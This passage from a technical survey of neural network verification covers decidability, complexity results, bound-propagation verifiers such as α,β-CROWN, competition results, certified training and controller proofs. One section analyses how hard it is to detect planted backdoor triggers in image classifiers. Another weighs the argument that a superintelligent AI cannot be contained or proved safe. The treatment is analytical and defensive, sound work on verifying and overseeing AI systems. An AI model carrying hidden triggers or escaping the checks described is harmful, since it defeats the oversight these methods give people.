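Many networks use smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), or the closely related tanh, and nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable for these networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connected this question to one the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that a program can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether this is still true with the exponential function added.

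If it is, sigmoid networks are decidable, because the condition y = sigmoid(x) can be rewritten as (e^x + 1)·y = e^x. In the other direction, Isac and colleagues needed a third, less common activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) - 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

Queries about networks with all these activations can therefore express logarithms and, by adding logarithms, multiplication. A complete verifier for such networks would settle Tarski's problem. This second direction is unproved for networks with only sigmoid and tanh activations, and verification is known to be decidable for those with a single hidden layer.

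Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture in number theory roughly rules out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Berarducci and Gallinaro's *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) also assumes the conjecture and reaches the same result through an explicit list of axioms. In September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* still listed decidability as a conjecture.

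Engineers can avoid the problem by accepting a small tolerance. Suppose outputs of 3 or more are undesired and the tolerance is 0.1. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within 0.1 of the undesired set, and "no" if every output stays more than 0.2 away. In between, either answer is acceptable. A network whose highest output is 2.75 gets a "no". Any "no" proves that no output comes within 0.1 of the undesired set. A "yes" may be a false alarm, because a network whose highest output is 2.95 gets one although it violates nothing.

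Allowing a tolerance restores decidability because the verifier never has to decide whether two values are exactly equal. It only has to compute exponentials to enough decimal places. Bournez and colleagues proved that the tolerant question is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with any of the common smooth activations. Their result doesn't cover attention, the central operation in language models.

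Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, which makes every question about a single network decidable in principle. An ACAS Xu network with five 32-bit inputs has at most 2^160 possible inputs, and a program could try them all, though it would take far more time than anyone has. Questions about a network that runs repeatedly on its own output also become decidable. If the network passes four 32-bit numbers from each step to the next, it has at most 2^128 states and must start repeating itself within that many steps, but at a billion steps per second that could take 10^22 years.

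Rounding doesn't make clever methods easier to find either. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for specifications written over bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

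### Hidden triggers and faulty weights

Wurm showed that, for a fixed ReLU network, the difficulty of verifying a property depends on how often the property switches between "for every" and "there is". Monotonicity uses only "for every pair of inputs", so verifying it is coNP-complete, just like verifying an ordinary specification. Wurm proved the same for the requirement that an output never depend on a secret part of the input. Many hyperproperties are thus in the same complexity class as rules about one input, although the verifier has to handle two copies of the network.

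Checking for backdoors is harder. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally unless an image carries a certain patch, called the trigger, in which case it gives the label an attacker chose. A complete search must determine whether some patch makes the network give that label to every image carrying it. Wurm proved that, when pixel values come from a finite list, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP and coNP. Under widely held assumptions about how these classes relate, no method that makes only polynomially many calls to an ordinary verifier can decide every case.

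Small cases are still manageable. A three-by-three patch of black or white pixels has 512 versions, and each needs one ordinary query. With 256 shades of grey, the same patch has about 5 × 10^21 versions.

Some detection tools make the search easier by letting pixel values vary continuously. Wurm shows that this can change the answer. In a network built from a Boolean formula, the value ½ can make a variable and its negation both count as false, which is impossible when the variable is either true or false. For the formula "u or not u or u", which is always true, the continuous search finds a trigger at ½ although neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. Wurm suggests this may be why detection tools sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The suggestion rests on a constructed example and still needs testing on trained networks.

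The other source of difficulty is uncertainty in the weights. Radiation or a deliberate attack can corrupt the memory that holds them, and analogue chips never store them exactly. Two neurons in a row with no activation function output w2·w1·x. If the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6x, and questions about it are linear programs. If each weight can be anywhere in a range, the output contains a product of unknowns, and the problem is no longer linear.

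Wurm asked whether some choice of weights within the given ranges, together with some allowed input, leads to an undesired output. This problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is therefore decidable, but at least as hard as any problem in NP. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, and narrowing the ranges doesn't make the problem easier, at least down to widths that shrink polynomially with the network's size. The result does require a network that uses some weight in two places, as image-processing networks commonly do. The complexity is open for networks without such sharing, and also when only one weight is uncertain.

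So an engineer cannot simply add the weights as extra variables to a verifier based on linear programs. A finite list of faults is easier to handle, because each fault gives a fixed network that an ordinary verifier can check. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, and if each takes 32 bits, there are 416,000 ways to flip a single bit. There are about 87 billion ways to flip two, and at that scale it makes more sense to use error-correcting memory than to verify every case.

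### Does undecidability rule out a proof of safety?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure can reliably keep a superintelligent AI from causing harm. A checker that could decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This is because, for any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P and, if P finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when P halts. Since a superintelligent machine could in principle run any program, they conclude that nobody can compute in general whether it is safe.

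The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. Developers need a verdict only on the system they plan to run, and they can refuse to run anything they fail to analyse. The theorem allows a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". However, if developers run only systems that have been proved safe, they will also exclude some safe and useful ones.

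Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations with proven properties, and requiring every run to end after finitely many steps.

A question about a system can be undecidable even when every part of the system halts. The width-4 network of Bournez and colleagues finishes each step after a fixed amount of arithmetic, yet where it ends up after unlimited repetition is undecidable. The designer also has to limit the number of repetitions or find an argument that covers them all. Such an argument is easy for the rule "replace x by 0.5x + 0.1". If x is between 0 and 0.5, the next value is between 0.1 and 0.35, so x always stays between 0 and 0.5. Safe parts can also be unsafe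 together. A tool that reads private files and a tool that sends email may each be harmless, but an agent that has both can leak the files.

With these additions, the reply refutes the claim that undecidability makes proofs of safety impossible. It is weaker for an AI that writes and runs its own code, because that comes close to running the arbitrary programs the theorem covers. Time limits and restricted tools make the question decidable, but answering it may take far too much computation. Both sides also assume a definition of harm that a program could check. For an advanced general-purpose AI, the lack of such a definition is probably a bigger obstacle than the halting problem.

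| System | Property | What is decidable | What the practitioner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, used once | No input in X gives an output in Y | Decidable; coNP-complete to prove | Runs a complete verifier and treats a timeout as "unknown" |
| ReLU network, repeated up to a limit | Never reaches Y within the limit | Decidable; finding a violation is NP-complete (limit in unary) or NEXP-complete (binary) | Keeps the limit small and claims nothing beyond it |
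| ReLU network, repeated without limit | Never reaches Y | Undecidable in general | Looks for a range of states that the system provably never leaves |
| Network with sigmoid or tanh | No input in X gives an output in Y, exactly | Open in general | Accepts a tolerance smaller than the safety margin |
| Network in fixed-width arithmetic | Specification written over bits | Decidable; PSPACE-complete | Proves the property with a margin and bounds the rounding error separately |
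| ReLU classifier of unknown origin | No trigger from a finite list of pixel values | Decidable; finding a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Limits the shape of the trigger and checks each candidate |
| Network with uncertain weights | No allowed fault leads to Y | Decidable; finding a fault is ∃ℝ-complete | Computes cautious bounds, lists likely faults or protects the memory |
| Arbitrary program | Never causes harm | Undecidable | Restricts the design and runs only what has a proof |

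## Proving a property of a single network

The leading tools compute bounds on the output that hold for a whole set of inputs, so they don't have to check phase patterns one by one. They split the set into cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle the query.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, usually works. It first searches for a counterexample, then computes limits once for all of X, and then splits X into cases and computes limits for each. It stops when it finds a counterexample or when the limits rule out a violation in every case. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

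The network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), with both inputs between -1 and 1, is enough to show every step. The pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2 are the values that enter the two ReLUs, and h1 and h2 are the ReLUs' outputs.

### Searching for a counterexample

The search usually uses projected gradient descent. It starts from a point in X, computes which small change to the inputs moves the output fastest towards a violation, and takes a step in that direction. If the step leaves X, the search moves the point back to the edge of X.

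Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.5 and the search starts at (0.2, 0.1). Both ReLUs are active there, so y equals 2·x1 and the search increases x1. A step to x1 = 1.2 leaves the square, so the search moves back to x1 = 1. This point is a counterexample because y is 2. The search would stall if it started at (-0.5, 0.1), because both ReLUs are inactive there and small changes to the input don't affect y. α,β-CROWN therefore starts from a large batch of points.

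For the specification y ≤ 2.5, every start ends with y at 2 or below, so the verifier moves on and attempts a proof.

### Intervals and linear bounds

The simplest way to bound the output is to propagate intervals through the network. Both pre-activations lie between -2 and 2, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is too weak to prove y ≤ 3. In fact, y can reach 4 only if x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 both equal 2, which requires x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, a point outside the square. The interval bound is loose because it is computed for each ReLU separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x1 and x2.

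Linear bounds preserve the connection. If a pre-activation z has the range [l, u] with l below 0 and u above 0, the ReLU's phase is undecided. Its graph then lies on or below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

The line gives 0 at z = l and u at z = u, as the ReLU does. With l = -2 and u = 2 it becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1, and adding the bounds for the two ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

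The x2 terms cancel, and the specification y ≤ 3 is proved for every point in the square.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a line, substitutes the formula for that ReLU's pre-activation, and repeats until only the inputs remain. To get an upper bound on the output, it uses an upper line wherever a ReLU's coefficient is positive and a lower line wherever it is negative. It also needs a range [l, u] for every ReLU's pre-activation, which it can get by running the same procedure with that pre-activation as the output. Li and colleagues say that one backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

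The gap between the upper line and the ReLU depends heavily on the range [l, u]. It is largest at z = 0, where it equals -ul/(u - l). For the range [-2, 2] this maximum is 1, but for [-0.1, 2] it is less than 0.1. If the range lies entirely on one side of 0, the ReLU is linear over it and there is no gap.

### What alpha and beta optimise

The upper line is fixed once l and u are known, but there is a choice of lower lines. For any slope α between 0 and 1, h ≥ αz holds on both sides of 0. A verifier that needs a lower bound on y can therefore use

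y ≥ α1·(x1 + x2) + α2·(x1 - x2)

On the full square, the best slopes are 0, which give y ≥ 0. Slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as -2. If X contains only points with x1 ≥ 0.5, slopes of 1 are best, because they give y ≥ 1 while slopes of 0 still give y ≥ 0. Since the best choice depends on the query, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bound.

Beta is for cases in which the verifier has assumed a phase. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced it because ordinary bound propagation cannot fully use such assumptions. Suppose h1 is active, so that x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and h1 = x1 + x2. With α2 = 0, the lower bound is y ≥ x1 + x2. Minimised over the whole square, this gives -2, at a point that breaks the assumption. But since x1 + x2 is at least 0 in this case, subtracting a non-negative multiple of it can only lower the right-hand side:

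y ≥ (x1 + x2) - β(x1 + x2) = (1 - β)(x1 + x2)

The limit is -2 when β = 0, -1 when β = 0.5, and 0, the true minimum, when β = 1. Mathematicians call β a Lagrange multiplier.

Beta can also show that a case contains no inputs. If x1 ≥ 0.5, then z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at least 1, so the two ReLUs cannot both be inactive. A verifier that assumes they are can derive y ≤ -β(z1 + z2) ≤ -β for every β ≥ 0. Increasing β lowers this bound without limit, which shows that the case is impossible. Wang and colleagues point out that without such a test, splitting combined with the older bounds was incomplete unless a slower solver checked for impossible cases.

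Every α between 0 and 1 and every β of at least 0 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop early or find poor values without producing a false proof. At worst, the bound is loose and verification needs more splitting.

### Splitting into cases

The bound of 3 on the full square is too loose to prove the specification y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier picks a ReLU, such as h1, and analyzes its two phases separately.

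If h1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so this case is finished. If h1 is active, then

y = x1 + x2 + h2 ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3

This is no better than before, and beta cannot improve it because the worst point, (1, 1), satisfies the assumption that h1 is active. The verifier therefore splits this case on h2. If h2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2, and if it is active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

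```
whole square: y ≤ 3, too loose
├── h1 inactive: y ≤ 2, proved
└── h1 active: y ≤ 3, too loose
    ├── h2 inactive: y ≤ 2, proved
    └── h2 active: y ≤ 2, proved
```

This method is called branch and bound. The tree has three leaves rather than four because the bound for an inactive h1 holds whichever phase h2 is in. On larger networks, one bound can cover an enormous number of phase patterns in the same way. A verifier can also save the finished tree and reuse it after a change.

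The order of splits affects the size of the tree. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound. A better rule tries the few most promising splits before choosing one. By switching to it, Wang and colleagues cut the average time per query on one image classifier from 226 to 118 seconds.

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. Splitting x1 at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes, in which the linear bounds on y are about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, so this proves y ≤ 2.5 as well. To choose which input to split, α,β-CROWN multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and picks the input with the largest product. The bound x1 + 2 does not contain x2, so α,β-CROWN splits x1.

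Input splitting works well for systems with few inputs, such as controllers, but an image with 3,072 input values has far too many ranges to cut. Input splitting may also never finish when the network's output can exactly reach the limit being proved. The tree above proves y ≤ 2, where 2 is the network's true maximum, but no finite number of input cuts can prove this with these bounds. The box that contains the corner (1, 1) always has points on both sides of the line x1 = x2, so h2 stays undecided there and the bound stays slightly above 2.

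A newer technique, Clip-and-Verify, removes part of the input set without splitting. The developers of α,β-CROWN describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In the small network, y ≤ x1 + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only where x1 is greater than 0.5. The verifier can discard the rest of the square and recompute the ranges, which are now [-0.5, 2]. The new bound is 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the proof needs no tree. The developers report that the technique can cut the size and running time of some control problems by more than half.

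Using loose bounds on many cases can solve more queries in less time than using a linear-programming solver to bound each case more tightly. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 queries about an image classifier, with a limit of one hour each. A tool based on linear programming averaged about 1,000 cases and 2,368 seconds per query, and left 36% of the queries unsolved. Their own tool averaged about 208,000 cases and 118 seconds per query, and left 3% unsolved. Much of the difference comes from graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound thousands of cases at once, while linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel.

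### Three alternatives

Mixed-integer programming gives the whole query to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z - l(1 - a)

If a is 1, the conditions force h = z, and if a is 0, they force h = 0. The optimiser first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which reproduces the sloping upper line and gives a maximum of 3 for the small network. It then restricts a to 0 or 1 and finds the exact maximum, 2, along with an input that attains it. The method suits small networks when the user wants the true worst case and not just a verdict. It scales poorly, and a solver of this kind timed out on 68% of the 100 queries in the 2021 comparison. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN itself uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after tightening l and u with its own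 bounds.

SMT solving, the approach behind Reluplex, combines a logical search over phases with a solver for the arithmetic. Modern versions also learn clauses that rule out combinations of phases already found to be impossible. Suppose the solver finds that h1 and h2 cannot both be inactive when x1 ≥ 0.5. It records the clause "h1 is active or h2 is active" and never tries that combination again, whatever the phases of the other ReLUs. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, a single clause can rule out a huge number of patterns. NeuralSAT combines learned clauses with bounds computed on a GPU, and its developers say it needs no tuning for each benchmark. General SMT solvers such as Z3 and dReal are useful when a specification mixes a network with other formulas. The advantage of SMT solving on queries that are mostly logic is less clear than it used to be. NeuralSAT solved all 100 competition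 queries that encode logical formulas as networks, but so did α,β-CROWN.

Set-based reachability pushes the whole input set forward, layer by layer, and keeps the resulting set. Many tools use zonotopes, which describe a set by a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between -1 and 1. Here h1 becomes z1/2 + 1/2 + e1/2, where e1 is a new unknown that covers the error, and h2 gets an unknown e2 in the same way. Their sum is

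y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2

so y lies between -1 and 3. The upper limit equals the one from linear bounds, while the lower limit includes negative values that a sum of ReLUs can never take. Exact methods cut the set wherever a ReLU changes phase. For the small network they produce four pieces whose outputs together cover exactly the range from 0 to 2, but the number of pieces can double with every undecided ReLU. Reachability is the natural choice when the set itself is needed, for example as the starting set for a controller's next step. The tool NNV can also use it to construct every input that violates a specification, which helps an engineer more than a single counterexample would.

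### How far the tools reach in 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the tools under the same conditions. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chose a machine with either more CPUs or a GPU. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, covering 467 networks. At least half of the participants had voted to include each benchmark. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others are scored in proportion, so the maximum total is 2,400.

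α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, followed by Vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote, with 2,278.6. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won in 2025, when the regular track had only 16 benchmarks.

It is hard to predict a new project's success rate from this 94%. One benchmark of sentence classifiers supplies almost a third of the instances, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them; without that benchmark, the rate is 91%. Several benchmarks leave out queries that simple methods can prove, which makes the competition harder than everyday use, but the teams are experts and can tune their tools to each benchmark. The minimal tool SuperSimple, which never splits, is a better guide to what a newcomer can expect. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. It was good at finding counterexamples,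 with 1,007, or 85% as many as the winner, but it found only 544 proofs, 27% as many. More sophisticated tools therefore help mostly with proving true properties.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. The effective input dimension is the number of input values that can vary in a query.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective input dimension | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
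| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

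### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It left more than a third of the vision transformer queries unsolved, even though VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as those transformers.

Size alone mainly slows each bound computation, while the number of undecided ReLUs depends on how much the inputs can change. The VGGNet16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel barely affects most pre-activations, so most ReLUs keep their phase and the network is nearly linear over X. Even changing every pixel can be manageable if the changes are small enough. The 18 proofs therefore cover small neighbourhoods of particular images, and they don't show that arbitrary properties of a network this size can be proved.

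Transformers are harder to verify because of attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes an attention layer as mainly two matrix multiplications and a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In each multiplication, both matrices depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products of unknowns.

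For the product of p and q, each between -1 and 1, the standard linear upper bounds are q - p + 1 and p - q + 1. At p = q = 0 both give 1, although the product is 0. Halving both ranges around 0 reduces this error to a quarter, but further splitting never removes it entirely, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after a single split. Attention also connects every part of the image with every other part, so errors in one part carry over to the others.

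The softmax adds further error, which *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) reduces. The method assumes that each score can vary separately within its interval, and it computes the exact minimum of any weighted sum of the softmax outputs. For two scores between -1 and 1, for example, the second output is smallest when the first score is 1 and the second is -1, which gives about 0.12. No method that uses only the intervals can give a tighter bound. But the scores in a real network all depend on the same image, so some of these combinations may never occur, and the bound remains somewhat loose.

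For these reasons, the transformer benchmark uses networks deliberately shrunk to two or three layers with three attention heads each. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and the queries allow each colour value to change by just 1/255 of its full range. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries without a penalty, which would be a large advance over α,β-CROWN's 123. But the benchmark excludes nearly all queries with a known counterexample, so it can hardly detect false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs independent confirmation. These transformers are many thousands of times smaller than the language models in everyday use.

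### Training a network so that proofs are easier

Developers who control the training can try to make the network easier to verify. The basic method of certified training uses interval bounds to track a box around each training image through the network. This gives the lowest score the correct label could get and the highest score each wrong label could get. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error computed from these worst-case scores.

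For example, the network ReLU(x + 10) - ReLU(x + 9) always outputs 1 when x is between -1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term between 9 and 11 and the second between 8 and 10, so it can only bound their difference between -1 and 3. A network that always outputs 1 behaves identically on these inputs, and its bound is exact. Ordinary training does not favour either network, but training on the bounds favours the simpler one.

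Certified training discourages large terms that partly cancel, which are often useful for fitting detailed data. This probably explains part of the loss of accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the loss from early methods as significant, and reports better trade-offs from mixing in adversarial training, which uses the worst inputs that a search can find. The paper improves on this by also training the new network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

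Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained with such a mixture. One of them, trained for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.04%. When the same architecture was trained for changes of up to 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell by 26 percentage points to 57.19%, and the share of images with proven robustness fell to 35.49%.

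Even these networks take a long time to verify. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 queries for each of the six, and 2,994 of the 60,000 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds. Those timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computing. On the hardest network, a wider version of the first, the verifier timed out on 14.33% of queries. This network has higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one, 85.37%, but a proved accuracy of only 60.28%. If all its unsolved queries turned out to be provable, its proved accuracy would reach 74.61%, while the narrower network could reach at most 72.62%. These results therefore don't show which of the two is more robust. Proved accuracy can be low because the network is fragile or because the verifier ran out of time, so a comparison of two networks also needs the number of timeouts.

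The competition included 60 of these queries, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) recommends training networks to be quick to verify instead of relying on ever longer time limits. It also finds that progress on larger input changes has stalled, and that properly tuned older methods do much better than previously reported. A fair comparison covers the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and provability, because a single setting can make either kind of method look best.

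Some design and training methods also make the verifier's search smaller. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a training method from 2019 that encourages each ReLU to keep one phase over the allowed inputs, which leaves fewer phase patterns to check. Another approach builds networks entirely from logic gates, so that an ordinary solver for logical formulas can verify them. A team that expects to revise its specification has an extra reason to consider such designs, since each revision may require new proofs.

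## Proving how a controlled system behaves over many steps

A proof about a single network covers one pass from inputs to outputs. When a network steers a car or a spacecraft, each output changes the next input, so a series of reasonable actions can still end in a collision. The network here is a policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate.

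In a closed loop, the network π maps the state x to an action u = π(x), and the environment model f gives the next state x′ = f(x, u). A safety property requires that no run from a set I of initial states ever enters a set U of unsafe states. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as reaching a goal. Checking these properties without a limit on the number of steps is undecidable in general, so none of the methods below settles every case.

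### How over-estimates grow

Reachability analysis tracks the whole set of possible states through the control loop, one step at a time. Suppose the environment adds the action to the state, so x′ = x + u, and the network computes u = ½·ReLU(-x) - ½·ReLU(x), which equals -x/2. Each step then halves x. If x starts between -1 and 1, analyzing the network alone gives the exact range for u, -0.5 to 0.5. Adding the intervals for x and u then gives a range for x′ of -1.5 to 1.5, which is too wide because it ignores how u depends on x and allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5.

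| Step | True range of x | Range from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 |

After three steps the computed range is 27 times too wide. If states beyond ±3 were unsafe, the verifier would report a possible violation even though the system is settling to 0. Even over-estimating the range by 1% at every step makes it about 145 times too wide after 500 steps.

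Linear bounds keep that connection. Here they give x′ ≤ x/4 + 1/4, so x′ is at most 0.5, which is the true limit. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extend this idea to the whole run. They enclose the environment's equations in linear bounds too, join all the steps into one large graph, and run branch and bound on it. Their algorithm can split a ReLU at any step or the range of any intermediate state, and the bounds keep the connections between states at different times.

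Reachability can sometimes prove safety for all time. If the set of states at one step lies inside the set at the step before, all later sets do too. In the example, the range ±0.5 lies inside ±1, so x never leaves ±1. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues check for this condition in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), using controllers that read their inputs so coarsely that the state space divides into finitely many cells with one action each. In their cruise-control experiments, every run met this condition within 200 steps.

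### Unrolling and k-induction

Bounded analysis makes k copies of the network, links them through the environment model, and checks whether a violation can occur within k steps. A counterexample is a complete run that an engineer can replay. The computation required grows quickly with k, since 50 steps of a network with 300 ReLUs make one query with 15,000 ReLUs.

k-induction extends a bounded result to all time. For a safety property P, it has two conditions:

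- Base: P holds in the first k states of every run that starts in I.
- Induction: whenever P holds in k consecutive states, wherever they are, it also holds in the next state.

With k = 1, this is ordinary mathematical induction. A larger k helps when one state doesn't give the verifier enough information. Suppose a controller works from an old measurement, so that each value is half the value two steps earlier, and P is the property that the value is within ±1. With k = 1, the induction condition fails because the current value may be 0.5 and the previous one 6, which makes the next value 3. With k = 2, the verifier assumes that the last two values are within ±1, so the next is within ±0.5 and the condition holds. If the first two values are also within ±1, P holds at every step.

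A failed induction condition does not prove that the system is unsafe. The value 6 in this example could never occur in a real run, and the verifier checked it only because the induction condition does not depend on where runs start.

### Conditions on a single step

A certificate is a function of the state that turns a claim about all time into conditions on one step. A barrier certificate B proves safety if

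- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in I,
- B(x) > 0 for every x in U,
- B(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0 for every state x.

A barrier function B proves safety if every run starts where B is at most 0, no step can take B above 0, and B is above 0 in every unsafe state. A Lyapunov function proves liveness. Like stored energy, it falls with each step until the system comes to rest at its goal.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine Lyapunov and barrier certificates for tasks in which a system must reach a goal while avoiding danger. Their certificate is a function V, bounded below, with constants α > β and ε > 0. V is at most β on the initial states and at least α on the unsafe states. From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

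For the system that halves x, V(x) = |x| works. Let the initial states be those within ±1, the goal those within ±0.1, and the unsafe states those at ±2 and beyond. Then β is 1 and α is 2, and ε is 0.05 because halving any |x| above 0.1 reduces it by more than 0.05. At that rate, V falls from 1 to 0.1 within 18 steps, so the system reaches the goal by then. It actually needs at most four steps, but proving the 18-step bound doesn't require simulating any runs.

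Finding V is the hard part. A common method is to train a second network to be the certificate. A verifier then searches for states that break one of the conditions, and training resumes with those states added. This repeats until the verifier proves that no such states remain.

### The docking study

The best-documented attempt to use these methods on a realistic controller is in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), where a spacecraft must dock with another in two dimensions. The spacecraft's state consists of two coordinates and two velocities, and the network sets the thrust in each direction. The researchers began with an existing controller that had two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

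The goal was to prove that the craft eventually moves towards its target. The distance to the target, |x| + |y|, doesn't always shrink, so the proof uses a weaker property, which requires either the distance or the sum of the two speeds to have fallen by more than some ε after k steps. If the distance never fell, the summed speed would have to keep falling by more than ε until it was negative, which is impossible.

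Verification of the original controller was slow, and in many regions it produced counterexamples for every k tried. In one counterexample, the craft started about 0.7 metres from the target and almost at rest, moved steadily away, and turned round only after many steps. It would probably have docked eventually, but verification with a small k could not prove this.

The researchers then redesigned the controller so that it would be easier to verify. They cut the hidden layers to 20 neurons each, replaced the smooth tanh activations with ReLUs, stopped showing the network its speed limit, and trained it from starting points within 5 metres instead of 150. They also changed the reward to use the same distance, d = |x| + |y|, as the property. Each step earned the increase in

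2·2^(-d/5) + 2·2^(-d/0.5)

The first term rewards progress from far away, and the second makes the reward for the last half metre about 15 times the reward for moving from 5 to 4.5 metres from the target. The new controller flew almost straight to the target from the starting point where the old one had gone the wrong way.

The proof covered positions within 25 metres of the target in each coordinate and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. The researchers divided this space into 25 regions and split those that timed out, ending with 71. All 71 passed, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. Half took less than two seconds each, the slowest took 72 minutes, and together they took just under four hours. Regions near the target were the hardest to verify.

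This result does not prove that the craft will dock, because a craft that starts to approach could still turn away. Mandal and colleagues state the missing property, that an approaching craft keeps getting closer, but leave its proof to future work. The argument also needs the proven property to hold in every state the craft visits, but the proof covers only a box that the craft might leave. The researchers tried other methods without success. When they divided the space into cells and drew an arrow for each possible move, they kept finding cycles, which would let the craft circle forever, and finer cells only produced longer cycles.

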